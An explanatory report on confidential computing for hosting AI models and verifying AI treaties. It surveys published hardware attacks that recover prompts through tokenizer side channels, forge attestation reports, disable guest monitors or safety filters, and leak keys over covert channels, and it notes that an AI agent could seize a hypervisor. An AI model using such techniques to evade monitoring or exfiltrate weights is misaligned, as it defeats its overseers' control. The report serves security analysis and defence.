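The objection is that commercial products are designed to stop a much weaker adversary. They are meant to protect a cloud customer from a dishonest administrator, but under a treaty the suspect may be the government of the country where the data center stands. That government could give its engineers months alone with the machines to try physical attacks, many of which the makers' security promises don't cover. If the chip maker is in the same country, the government could also force it to certify a false signing key. Gloria Z accepts that a company gains little from defending against such an adversary, so commercial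 demand is unlikely to solve this part of the problem.

Some proposed remedies reduce the dependence on one maker. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting guarantee processors from three manufacturers beside each AI chip and having them vote, although one compromised processor might sabotage the chip's work. Rival states could also take apart randomly chosen chips and compare them with the published design. Power probes and network taps work without the maker's signature, but inspectors must be able to enter the building and return to it.

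A treaty may not need perfect detection of cheating. Petrie and colleagues used a simple game-theory model to study when states would keep to an agreement. The agreement was stable if the parties detected cheating early enough that the cheater had at most a 75% chance of winning an AI race, saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe from an uncontrolled race, and did not regard winning as vastly better than the existing balance of power. The model shows why early detection matters, but its percentages are assumptions about how governments think.

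Attestation is already a reasonable tool for a domestic regulator. Petrie and Aarne think its limited security may be enough for that use, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break its own hardware. Between rival states, attestation could support inspections but not replace them. *How to Catch a GPU* does not cover how the United States and China would check that each was enforcing the rules at home.

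## Experiments on what a host can still observe

A host that cannot read a guest's memory still allocates memory and processor time to the guest, shares the processor's caches with it and carries all of its network traffic. Each of these gives the host some information about what the guest is doing. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) used such information to recover most of the text of test prompts typed to a language model inside an Intel TDX guest.

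### What stays visible

| What the host can observe | Why it can | What this may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pages the guest touches | The host manages memory | Which part of a program is running, or which part of a table it is using |
| Cache lines the guest touches | Host and guest share caches | The same, in units of 64 bytes instead of 4,096 |
| Performance counters | Some processors let the host count a guest's operations | Which way a program branched |
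| Network traffic | It passes through the host | The length and timing of prompts and answers |
| Repeated ciphertext | AMD processors without ciphertext hiding let the host read it | When an old value returns to the same place in memory |

Traffic is the easiest of these to collect. Encryption hides the words of a message but not its approximate length. If a chatbot sends each token in a separate message, someone watching the network can work out how many letters each token has. In a 2024 study cited by Hornetz and colleagues, Carlini and Nasr found that a network observer could also learn limited information, such as the topic of a conversation, from how long models took to respond.

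Memory accesses can reveal much more, because many programs use their input to decide where to look next.

### Why a tokenizer reveals the prompt

Language models work on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens and looks up each token's number in a table. The table for Llama 3.2 has 128,256 entries. The entries for "Hello" and "World" are at different memory addresses, so the addresses the tokenizer reads depend on the text.

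The host can't read the table inside the guest, but anyone can download the same vocabulary with the public model. Once the host knows where each entry is, it can turn a list of visited locations into a list of tokens. This doesn't require the model's weights, and companies that adapt a public model usually keep its vocabulary, so encrypting the adapted weights does not help. A completely private vocabulary would block the attack in its published form, but Hornetz and colleagues consider such vocabularies rare.

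In the test, Llama's table covered 2,175 pages, or about 59 entries per page. A host that saw which page the tokenizer accessed would narrow a token from 128,256 possibilities to about 59. Each page contains 64 cache lines, so also seeing which line it accessed usually leaves very few candidates.

The GPU's confidential mode gives no protection here, because tokenizing normally happens on the CPU before the prompt reaches the GPU. The model's own arithmetic probably reveals less, because a standard model reads all its weights for every token, regardless of the text. In a mixture-of-experts model, some of the weights used depend on the text, so the model could in principle leak information about the text if it ran on a CPU that the host was watching.

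### TDXRay

The TDX module keeps the hypervisor from editing a guest's private page tables, but the hypervisor can have the module block a page temporarily. Cloud providers use this function when they move a running guest to another machine. If the guest touches a blocked page, the hypervisor can identify that page.

The host can also detect a guest's use of individual cache lines. When the host tries to read a guest's private memory, it gets no data, but the time the read takes depends on whether the guest recently used the line being read. In a security review written before the hardware was available for testing, Google (2023) had already listed blocked pages as a possible way to watch a TDX guest.

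Hornetz and colleagues assumed a host that controlled all its own software but had no physical access to the processor and no help from the guest. They tested three Intel server processors (the Xeon Silver 4510, Xeon Gold 6526Y and Xeon 6736P) and report that all three were affected.

The paper's first test used an old version of AES that looks up values in tables. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disables this version by default, but researchers still use it to compare attacks. Attacks using the two most reliable signals succeeded in all 1,000 runs, taking 89 and 170 milliseconds on average. They recovered only part of the key's first byte, although the abstract describes this as recovering the secret key.

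The language-model test is more relevant to hosted AI. Hornetz and colleagues attacked llama.cpp, a program for running open models, while it ran the 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They sent it 500 one-sentence questions and, separately, 500 invented personal profiles, and observed each prompt only once.

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between recovered and original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
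| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Profiles with the Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Profiles with complete credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Average time to tokenize a question while observed | 62.1 ms | 346 ms |

The similarity score is

1 − d / max(|P|, |P′|)

Here P is the original text, P′ is the recovered text, and d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other. In one profile, the attack recovered "Rosewood Ave." as "Rosewood Ave/". One of the 13 characters is wrong, which gives a score of 92%, but the address is still readable. For the questions, another language model, GPT-5 nano, first separated the prompt from stray fragments in the output. The profile results didn't need this step.

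These scores apply only once the host has found the table in the guest's memory. Finding it took about six hours and thousands of the attackers' own prompts for Llama, and slowed the model roughly tenfold. The result stays valid until the program restarts, so the host can do the work once and then observe many users.

The test was easier than attacking a busy commercial service. Each guest had one virtual processor, and Hornetz and colleagues fixed the processor's speed to reduce noise. A large service tokenizes prompts from many users at once, which would mix their traces. A host that controls the guest's schedule might still separate them. Other tokenizers also rely on table lookups, but the detailed tests covered only llama.cpp.

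The experiment shows that these processors leak prompts under these conditions. It does not show how often hosts read real customers' prompts this way, because the researchers used no production systems or user data. A lack of known cases would not be very reassuring, since users would have little reason to suspect anything if a prompt took a third of a second longer.

A program inside the guest could also use page visits as a covert channel. If it can choose among 2,048 pages and the host sees which one it touches, each visit carries 11 bits. Twenty-four visits would be enough to send a 256-bit key.

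### How the companies responded

Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. Their account of the disclosure includes no replies from the six companies other than Intel, so it is unclear which of them changed their tokenizers. Several of the researchers work at Google.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a security announcement published in response, attributes the leak to memory accesses that depend on secrets. Intel says guest software can prevent the attack by following the company's advice on side channels. The announcement offers no hardware fix, although Intel says such research informs its future responses.

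Single-stepping, which means interrupting a guest after every instruction, gives an attacker a much more detailed record of what the guest is doing. Intel changed the TDX module to stop the known methods, but *TDXploit* describes a new one that stepped accurately more than 99.99% of the time. According to Hornetz and colleagues, each step took about 3.7 milliseconds, so a million instructions would take about an hour. They expected this delay to make the attack easy to detect and said Intel planned a fix.

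### Earlier leaks from AMD SEV-SNP

On AMD processors without ciphertext hiding, a hypervisor can read the ciphertext in a guest's memory and watch for repeats. Giner, Neela and Gruss explain in *Cohere+Reload* that this access also requires the processor to keep the encrypted and decrypted versions of the guest's data consistent. They used this requirement to restore precise cache attacks that SEV-SNP's restrictions had blocked.

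Performance counters also leak information. These circuits count events such as branches and multiplications to help engineers find out why a program is slow. Suppose a signing routine does one multiplication when a bit of its key is 0 and two when the bit is 1. A host that reads counts of 2, 1, 2 and 2 can work out that the bits are 1011.

Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues showed in *CounterSEVeillance* (2025) that a hypervisor could read performance counters for 228 kinds of event in SEV-SNP guests. By combining the counters with single-stepping, they recovered a complete 4,096-bit RSA key from one signature in less than eight minutes. Ciphertext hiding does not stop this attack, because the counters measure processor activity rather than memory contents.

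Ciphertext hiding also does not help once a host has disabled the underlying protection. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that *Mior* (2026), an attack that also lets the host change a guest's memory, worked with ciphertext hiding turned on.

### Skyfall

TDXRay infers data from the memory locations a program accesses. *SKYFALL*, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google made public in November 2026, describes an attack on AMD processors that recovers the data itself.

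The flaw involves the way predictor, a circuit that speeds up cache searches. A piece of data can be in any of several slots, called ways. The processor predicts the slot from a short hash of the address and checks the full address afterwards. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the processor may briefly use data from the wrong slot before it detects the mistake. This can affect the timing of later instructions enough for an attacker to recover the data.

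The Register's *AMD, boffins clash over chip data-leak claims* (2020) covered an earlier leak through the way predictor, though AMD disputed it. In July 2025, AMD disclosed another group of flaws, Transient Scheduler Attacks, and issued fixes. Skyfall exploits gaps in those fixes. It shows that the predictor also hashes physical addresses and addresses used only inside the processor, so an ordinary memory access can collide with protected data.

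An attacker must control the hypervisor to use this attack against a guest. The Hacker News explains that when a hypervisor deliberately makes a guest fail to start, the processor has already put part of the guest's saved state in the cache. The processor then skips the usual cleanup, so the hypervisor can recover the data left there.

The researchers obtained a guest's saved register values and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they changed the guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A real host could not do this to a customer's attested guest, but the researchers say a real attacker could instead single-step the guest until the key reached the registers. Skyfall can also read a guest's memory, but with tighter limits. Outside the guest, the researchers recovered decrypted microcode updates (AMD's low-level instructions for the processor) and protected memory belonging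 to the machine's firmware.

A stolen disk-encryption key would expose any encrypted weights that the company keeps on that disk.

AMD assigned the flaw CVE-2026-40671 and lists a microcode fix dated August 12, 2026. It planned to send firmware containing the fix to server makers in November, with fixes for embedded chips to follow. Server makers then have to pass the update on, and the host has to install it, so a customer should require the fixed version in the attestation report before releasing a key.

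### Defences and what they cost

The usual software defence is to make a program access memory in the same pattern whatever its secrets are. For a tokenizer, the simplest method is to read the whole table for every lookup. At 64 bytes per entry, each lookup in Llama's table would read about 8.2 megabytes, and a thousand lookups would read 8.2 gigabytes.

Hornetz and colleagues tried a faster method, an oblivious map, which rearranges its accesses so that an observer cannot distinguish one lookup from another. Tokenizing was 52 to 369 times slower than with an ordinary table, depending on the maximum token length, but each token still took only microseconds. At 10 microseconds per token, a 10,000-token prompt would take a tenth of a second. They measured this on a desktop processor outside TDX, so a server's figures could differ.

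The map reserves the same space for every token, and Llama's longest token takes up 128 bytes. A limit of 16 bytes would exclude only 0.045% of the tokens in a large sample of Wikipedia text, while a limit of 8 bytes would exclude about 10%. The tokenizer would have to split the excluded tokens into smaller ones, which would change the model's input. Shorter limits also increased the relative slowdown, so there is little reason to choose the smallest limit.

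An oblivious tokenizer protects only the tokenizer's lookups. The guest also has to turn the model's output back into text, and Hornetz and colleagues say the attack could be adapted to steal responses. A word filter or a document search could leak in a similar way, so developers would have to examine every part of the program that handles a prompt.

Defenders could also make the table harder to locate. A secret, random arrangement would force the attacker to work it out first, but might leave other patterns to exploit. Restarting the tokenizer every hour would defeat the six-hour search, though Hornetz and colleagues also describe faster ones.

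A monitor inside the guest could look for the unusual page faults and cache misses that TDXRay causes. TDX gives guests reliable performance counters for this purpose. Nobody has measured how well such a monitor would detect TDXRay or how many false alarms it would raise.

Padding hides the length of network messages. If a service sent a 64-byte block for each token at 50 tokens a second, it would use only 3.2 kilobytes a second, so hiding the length of each token takes little bandwidth. Hiding the length of the whole answer takes more, because padding a 200-token answer to 2,000 tokens means sending ten times as much data. The host might still notice the GPU's power use fall when the real answer ended, unless the GPU kept doing dummy work.

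Renting a dedicated machine stops other customers from watching through shared caches, but the host can still watch because its hypervisor runs on the same machine. Reserving some cores for the guest would not be enough either, because one of the TDXRay signals works from any core. A company that owns and runs its own machine avoids the hostile cloud provider, but it loses the convenience of renting, and an intruder or an AI agent could still gain control of the host.

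### Who has to fix a side channel

Intel and AMD leave many side channels for programmers to address, and there is a reasonable argument for doing so. A processor cannot distinguish secret data from other data, and hiding every program's memory accesses could make all programs much slower. A developer can protect just the few routines that need it.

Hornetz and colleagues object that developers have lacked practical tools for finding these leaks. Many developers also use libraries whose programmers never expected a hostile host to watch each memory access. A developer might protect the encryption code and still expose every prompt through the tokenizer.

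Only the chip maker can make some of the fixes. Intel provides no setting that lets a TDX guest forbid the host from blocking its pages, even if the guest never needs to move between machines. Adding one would remove the page-level signal. Intel could also change its caches so that a host's access no longer interferes with a guest's cache line, but that would require new processors. Hornetz and colleagues did not measure the overhead of either change.

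Skyfall is a stronger case for holding the processor maker responsible. A tokenizer can be written so that its memory accesses don't reveal text, but every program has to put data in registers, and more careful guest software would not reliably protect that data. AMD issued a processor fix.

The person typing the prompt has the least control, and can neither install firmware nor replace a company's tokenizer.

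## Experiments on what a host can still alter through software

A host that can change a guest's memory can do more damage than one that can only observe the guest. It could switch off the inference server's safety filter, erase entries from a protected log, or make the guest send out its keys. SEV-SNP is supposed to prevent hosts from changing guest memory, but in 2026 researchers published several ways to do so on AMD processors without physical tools. Most of them also let the host obtain a correctly signed attestation report for software that the guest was not running.

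### StackWarp

A running program keeps intermediate values and the addresses it has to return to in an area of memory called the stack. A register called the stack pointer tracks the program's current position in the stack. If the pointer is wrong, the program reads the wrong values or continues from the wrong instruction.

*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues at the German security research center CISPA, showed that a hypervisor could shift a guest's stack pointer. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* attributes the flaw, CVE-2025-29943, to access controls that failed to stop the hypervisor from setting an internal configuration bit. The attack depends on simultaneous multithreading, in which one processor core runs two streams of instructions at once. The guest runs in one stream while the hypervisor changes the bit from the other.

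The host never sees decrypted memory in this attack, so encryption does not prevent it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack could recover a 2,048-bit RSA private key from a single faulty signature. This is possible because programs often compute an RSA signature in two halves, and if one half has an error, anyone who sees the faulty signature may be able to factor the public key. The attack could also bypass the password checks of two standard Linux tools and run code in the guest's kernel. A host could then disable any monitor that relies on the kernel. As with any takeover after launch, a later attestation report would look normal.

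CISPA lists Zen 1 through Zen 5, all of AMD's core designs since 2017, as affected, though SEV-SNP is available only from Zen 3 onward. AMD released microcode fixes in July and October 2025, before the attack became public in January 2026, and scheduled fixes for some embedded processors for April 2026. SecurityWeek considers a real attack unlikely. A customer who is still concerned can forbid multithreading in the guest's launch policy, which the attestation report includes, but this gives up some processing capacity.

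### Memory routes that the host could change

The other attacks exploit AMD's security processor, which sets up the reverse map table that records who owns each memory page. The table is in ordinary memory, so the security processor has to write to it over Infinity Fabric, the network inside the chip that connects the cores, memory controllers and devices.

Routing rules in that network determine where each request goes. The security processor sets the rules for memory before the main cores start. The boot firmware, often called the BIOS or UEFI, sets the rules for devices, since the motherboard's maker knows which devices are attached. AMD does not trust this firmware, but the device rules it sets were supposed to have no effect on memory.

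In Fabricked (CVE-2025-54510), Schlüter and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that the device rules took priority for requests from the security processor. A host that controlled the boot firmware and the hypervisor could divert the security processor's writes during table setup. Setup finished without an error, but the table still held whatever the hypervisor had left there, and the hypervisor could keep editing it. The chip can lock its routing rules, but it relied on the untrusted firmware to request this. Tom's Hardware reports a success rate of 100%.

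*BREAKFAST*, which Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde presented at the IEEE's 2026 security and privacy conference, describes an attack that needed only the hypervisor. A hypervisor regularly has the security processor do jobs for it, such as moving a guest's page, and supplies the addresses. It could also change the addresses of some components inside the chip so that they overlapped with memory. The security processor then wrote to one of those components, with the highest privilege on the chip, while carrying out what looked like a routine job. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, a trusted program that a less trusted one tricks into misusing its authority. The hypervisor gained control over the chip's internal settings and used it to turn off the check that keeps devices out of guests' memory. The attack took between 1 and 25 milliseconds.

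Both attacks worked because the security processor relied on memory addresses leading to memory. It checks that the addresses a hypervisor supplies don't overlap with protected regions, but this doesn't help if untrusted software can change where an address leads. In BREAKFAST, the security processor also used its full privilege for jobs that didn't require it. XCA, the researchers' website for this family of attacks, lists this as a separate root cause. Giersfeld and colleagues propose a stopgap for each cause, along with broader changes to the design, because they expect the same weaknesses to allow other attacks.

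XCA's *Staleus* (2026) describes a later attack that makes the security processor ignore the main cores' caches, without changing the routes. The security processor then reads old data from memory while the caches hold newer values, and the cores can later overwrite what it wrote. The hypervisor could again change a guest's protected records.

Mior, which became public in November 2026, also targeted the table's setup. The host diverted the security processor's writes to the memory of a graphics card. According to The Hacker News, the researchers used a card because they believe the security processor reads its values back to check them, and a card could return the right ones. The check passed while part of the real table stayed uninitialized, including the entry that protects the table itself. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers describe *Mior* as software-only on their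 page, although the machine needs a device that the host controls. Servers that run AI models usually already have several GPUs, so this is probably not much of an obstacle.

*RMPocalypse*, from October 2025, had already shown that overwriting 8 bytes of the table during setup could compromise all of it.

### How a false report gets a valid signature

The security processor saves a guest's launch measurement and settings in a page that it encrypts with its own key, and the reverse map table protects that page from changes. Whenever the guest requests an attestation report, the security processor takes the measurement from this page rather than measuring the guest again.

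A host that controls the table can therefore change what later reports contain. In one Mior test, the researchers copied a harmless guest's measurement into a malicious guest's record. The malicious guest's reports then described the harmless software.

Suppose the host in the rented-machine example starts an altered inference server that keeps a copy of every prompt, and assigns it the genuine server's measurement. The company's key server sends a nonce and receives a fresh report. AMD's certificates cover the signing key, the hash matches, and the firmware version is the machine's real one. If the key server accepts that version, it releases the key to the weights, and the altered server decrypts them.

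The defences against relay attacks would not detect this, because the connection ends at the guest that requested the report. TEE Anchor would not detect it either if the machine belongs to the provider the customer expected. A GPU's own report could be accurate, but it does not describe the guest.

The host can also attack a genuine guest after it has passed attestation. SEV-SNP has a debugging mode that lets a hypervisor read and write a guest's memory through the security processor. The guest's policy normally forbids debugging, and the attestation report shows this. In each of the attacks on the security processor, researchers switched debugging on for a guest that had started with it off. A host could therefore read the weights even though the company had received a true report and released its key properly.

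### What the host has to control

| Attack | Control needed | Processors | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Hypervisor, with multithreading on | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Microcode in July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Zen 5 tested | Firmware fix |
| BREAKFAST | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 tested | Assigned CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 tested | Advisory for CVE-2025-54509 |
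| Mior | Hypervisor, boot firmware and a device | Zen 5 tested; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | Firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |

A cloud provider controls everything in the second column, so the differences matter little if the provider is the adversary. They matter more if the adversary is an intruder or an AI agent that has taken over the hypervisor. Control of the hypervisor would be enough for BREAKFAST or Staleus. For Fabricked or Mior, the attacker would also have to replace the boot firmware and restart the machine, which would give the provider more chances to notice.

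Servers often have a remote management controller that can replace that firmware without a visit to the data center. Schlüter and colleagues note that cloud providers stop customers who rent whole machines from changing the firmware, but the providers' own administrators need some way to install updates.

The attestation report would not show that the boot firmware had been altered. According to AMD, the report covers four pieces of the company's own code: the security processor's boot loader and operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware, and the main processor's microcode. AMD lists the BIOS as untrusted, and the hardware does not measure it for the report. Leaving it out makes sense if the BIOS cannot affect the guest's security, but Fabricked and Mior showed that it could.

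### How a fix shows up in later reports

AMD gives each measured component a security version number, and updates raise that number. A key server's check for recent firmware works only if old firmware cannot be passed off as new.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how AMD tries to ensure this. Every chip has a secret root seed. Leaving aside the fact that several components each have their own number, the processor derives the secret for version v by hashing the seed 255 − v times:

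K_v = H^(255 − v)(seed)

The signing key comes from K_v, the secret for firmware version v. Computing this secret takes 231 hashes for version 24 and 232 for version 23, so firmware at version 24 can hash its secret once more to get the secret for version 23. Firmware at version 23 cannot compute the secret for version 24, because that would require reversing the hash.

Suppose version 24 fixes Mior. A host that keeps version 23 can still forge a guest's measurement, but the security processor signs the report with the key for version 23, so a key server that requires version 24 will reject the report.

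The fix has to be in a component that the attestation report covers. The BIOS updates recommended in news articles and advisories also contain AMD's signed firmware for the security processor, and a customer can verify that firmware's version. A fix made only in the BIOS would be much less useful, since a hostile host could remove it without changing the attestation report.

Version checks also depend on somebody updating the policy. A key server that accepts any report with a valid signature will keep accepting forged ones after the fix is available. Raising the minimum version cuts off every machine the provider hasn't updated, so a company whose service runs on a thousand machines may have to choose between an outage and a few more weeks of risk.

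A report that the company accepted before the fix remains untrustworthy. The company can replace its TLS keys and re-encrypt the stored weights under a new key, but neither step recovers weights or prompts that a host has already copied.

### How long the machines were exposed

Researchers demonstrated both Fabricked and Mior on the EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 processor that AMD launched on October 10, 2024. If both flaws were there from the start, the exposure looks like this:

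| | Fabricked | Mior |
|---|---|---|
| From launch until AMD learned of it, or dated its firmware fix | About 10 months (August 2025) | About 22 months (August 12, 2026) |
| From then until the attack became public | About 8 months (April 2026) | About 3 months (November 2026) |
| Total from launch to publication | About 18 months | About 25 months |

For most of these eight months, a customer who required the latest firmware and checked every field of the report could still have accepted a false one. The researchers reported BREAKFAST and Staleus to AMD in September 2025, so by the end of that month AMD knew of at least three ways to forge a report, including Fabricked.

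Flaws are normally kept secret while the manufacturer prepares a fix, so that attackers who have not found them don't learn the details. The details of Mior came out before most of the repair could reach customers. AMD planned to send the platform firmware to server makers in December, at least 18 days after The Hacker News article of November 13. Like the Skyfall fix, the firmware would take more time after that to reach customers' machines. In the meantime, a host that wanted to use Mior could read the paper and follow a link to the code on the researchers' page.

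These figures measure the opportunity for hosts to attack customers and do not show that any host has done so. The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, though, because a forged report is meant to look real, and Giersfeld and colleagues describe their attack as hard to detect.

### When an update cannot restore trust

Version numbers protect a verifier only while the root seed stays secret. Shen and Qin used software to extract that seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They assumed a host that controlled the hypervisor and could install older firmware.

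In 2021, AMD disclosed a flaw in how Milan decrypts its firmware, without giving technical details. Shen and Qin found a way to use the flaw to run their own code on the security processor. That alone should have exposed only the secrets of old firmware versions. However, AMD had protected the chip's fuses, which store permanent values, against reading but not properly against writing, and this let Shen and Qin recover the seed.

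Anyone who has a chip's seed can compute the key for every firmware version, including versions AMD has not released yet. They can forge a report that shows any measurement and firmware version number, so requiring the newest version does not help. An ordinary update can't replace the seed or the code built into the chip that first handles the seed.

Shen and Qin told AMD about the first flaw on January 6, 2026, and about the theft of the seed on April 8. AMD asked them to keep the first flaw secret until May 12. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan processors. Each chip has its own seed, so stealing one does not compromise every machine. Refusing all reports from Milan processors is probably the safest policy for a customer with valuable weights. Checking the Chip ID against a provider's list would exclude an identity stolen from a chip that isn't on the list, but would not help if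 the identity came from one of the provider's own chips.

### Does Intel TDX do better?

None of the attacks described so far forged a TDX report through software. The closest result is Heckler, an attack from 2024. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* describes how a hostile hypervisor sent guests unexpected interrupts, which changed their data and the order in which their programs ran. The attack targeted both TDX and SEV-SNP, so the host's software can alter TDX guests too. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues forged TDX reports in *DDRop* (2026), but they used an interposer fitted to the machine's memory.

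Some of the difference comes from the design. TDX has no separate security processor with its own path to memory. Intel's trusted module runs on the main cores, so an attack that gives a security processor and the main cores different views of memory cannot work. XCA says that Staleus does not apply to TDX or Arm CCA for this reason. Intel also supplies signed software for different motherboards, whereas AMD lets the motherboard maker set many of the routes and then checks the result.

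But AMD's openness has also made its processors easier to study, which probably added to its count of published flaws. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to know whether either company's processors would detect bad routing, since a routing mistake could break TDX as well. They quickly gave up on Intel because its checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. Giersfeld and colleagues found the movable components by reading processor startup code that AMD had published. AMD has also released the security processor's SEV firmware for one Zen 4 line.

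The count also strongly reflects one laboratory's interests. Fabricked, BREAKFAST, Staleus and Mior all came from ETH Zurich and attack the same part of the chip. A similar team with equal access to Intel's design might find no flaws, or several in a year. Google's joint review with Intel is some evidence about TDX, though outsiders cannot repeat it in the same way.

TDX's resistance to Staleus follows from its architecture. The evidence that TDX resists attacks like Fabricked is much weaker, because researchers who looked for such attacks could not examine the check that would have to stop them.

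## Experiments with physical access to memory

The processor encrypts a guest's data before sending it over the memory bus to modules that anyone who opens the server can reach. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four experiments that show what such a person could do. In each, they fitted an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module, and assumed that the attacker also controlled the host's software.

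The equipment was cheap. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues tapped a memory bus for under $1,000, while earlier work they cite put the cost at around $170,000. SecurityWeek puts the cost of WireTap at under $1,000 as well. KU Leuven puts Battering RAM's interposer at less than 50 euros. De Meulemeester and colleagues list $159 of parts for DDRop, not counting research or assembly. They have published their designs, so anyone who copies the attack can skip most of the research.

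| Experiment | Hardware attacked | Equipment | What the interposer did | Guarantee broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Watched traffic | Secrecy |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirected addresses | Integrity and freshness |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Watched traffic | Secrecy |
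| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | $159 in parts | Dropped writes | Freshness, and through it integrity |

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. Current cloud servers use DDR5.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

The WireTap team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observed encrypted memory traffic, without altering it. Memory encryption on these servers is deterministic, so the team could match repeated ciphertexts to the values that the signing code used and recover a machine's SGX attestation key. This took within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The Hacker News' *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX* (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that an attacker with this key can pass for genuine SGX hardware while running the code outside SGX's protection.

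Battering RAM used an interposer to change what the processor read. BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same researchers, had broken AMD's protections in 2024 with $10 of equipment, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. The startup check for aliased addresses assumes that memory will keep behaving as it did when the machine started. Battering RAM got past this check because the interposer began redirecting addresses only afterwards.

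According to Intel, the Battering RAM attack gave the researchers read and write access to any SGX-protected memory. The Hacker News' *50 Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel* (2025) reports that an attacker could also corrupt encrypted memory or replay its old contents, because there is no freshness check.

Neither team could test TDX. As Keysight (2025) points out, TDX servers use DDR5, and both interposers supported only DDR4.

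### TEE.fail

The WireTap team then built an interposer for DDR5. Chuang and colleagues used it to observe memory traffic in servers with fifth-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that describes the attack as taking three minutes.

Ciphertext hiding on the Zen 5 processors did not prevent the attack, because the interposer read the memory bus directly. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL running inside a confidential virtual machine, even though OpenSSL's signing code takes the same time whatever the key is.

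Reports from Intel's SGX and TDX both depend on one Intel-signed enclave in each machine, which certifies the keys that sign the reports. Chuang and colleagues recovered this enclave's certifying key from a machine whose attestation status was fully up to date. They could then certify their own signing keys and produce a valid report with any contents.

### What one stolen key opens

Each processor has its own key, but Keysight explains that stealing one key affects more than one machine, because a verifier who receives a valid report cannot know whether the key that signed it has leaked.

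An attacker who buys one Xeon server and extracts its attestation key at home can use that key on any unprotected machine to sign a report that passes all the key server's checks. The key server then sends that machine the decryption key for the model weights. The same stolen attestation key could be used on a thousand unprotected machines. A careful verifier might notice the same Chip ID appearing in many places, but separate customers have little reason to compare the Chip IDs they have seen. The stolen key works until Intel revokes it or verifiers require newer firmware than it can attest to.

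The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation without stealing anything from a GPU. They took a genuine GPU report from a different computer and presented it as coming from their own. The verifier relied on the processor's report to confirm that a protected guest was using the GPU, and the researchers could forge that report.

They demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a software kit for running packaged programs under TDX. One hosts programming notebooks and the other is a chat front end for a language model. Both passed attestation while their work ran with no TEE protection. A user of the chat front end who checked every signature would have found nothing wrong, even though the operator could have read every prompt.

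Securing the attestation keys would not protect other keys held in enclaves. Secret, a blockchain network valued at about $57 million, keeps the same master key in an enclave on each machine that validates its transactions. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one such enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without forging an attestation report.

An inference service has a similar weakness. If the host extracts the guest's private key from memory, it can decrypt the key server's message and get the decryption key for the weights. If a company runs a thousand guests with the same encrypted weights, one altered machine would be enough to expose those weights.

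### DDRop

TEE.fail could read memory on DDR5 servers but not change it. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDR5's new command format had also blocked the redirection that Battering RAM relied on. DDRop discards writes instead, so the old ciphertext stays in memory and decrypts without an error when the processor reads it back.

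Dropping a write does the most damage when the write was meant to erase something. A TDX guest's secure page tables are in ordinary memory, and the TDX module treats a page it has just cleared for a new table as empty. De Meulemeester and colleagues dropped the writes that clear the page, so its old contents remained, and a guest under their control could then reach any physical address in the machine. This step of the attack worked every time.

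They used it to switch another guest into debugging mode, copy its memory in plaintext and restore the original settings. That guest kept running, and its attestation status did not change. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, so at least one of five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time.

The researchers also forged a launch measurement. They started their own guest, which could contain any back door, and overwrote its measurement with that of approved software. The TDX module then issued a valid report for the guest.

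Intel's optional cryptographic integrity mode stops the attack on other guests, because data written with one guest's key fails another guest's checks. It does not stop the attacker from forging the measurement, because the attacker's guest changes records encrypted under its own key. The forgery matters more for the company in the rented-machine example. The optional mode protects an inference server that is already running, but the key server still cannot verify whether it is sending the weights' key to that server or to an altered copy.

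SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD SEV-SNP as more limited than on Intel TDX. A customer who chose TDX because of AMD's run of software flaws would therefore be worse off against this attack.

### "Out of scope" in three settings

Intel and AMD have responded to these attacks in much the same way. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the protection its memory encryption offers and that it did not plan to issue a CVE, and it kept that position after TEE.fail. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no plans for a fix, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. SC Media reports that both companies responded the same way to DDRop.

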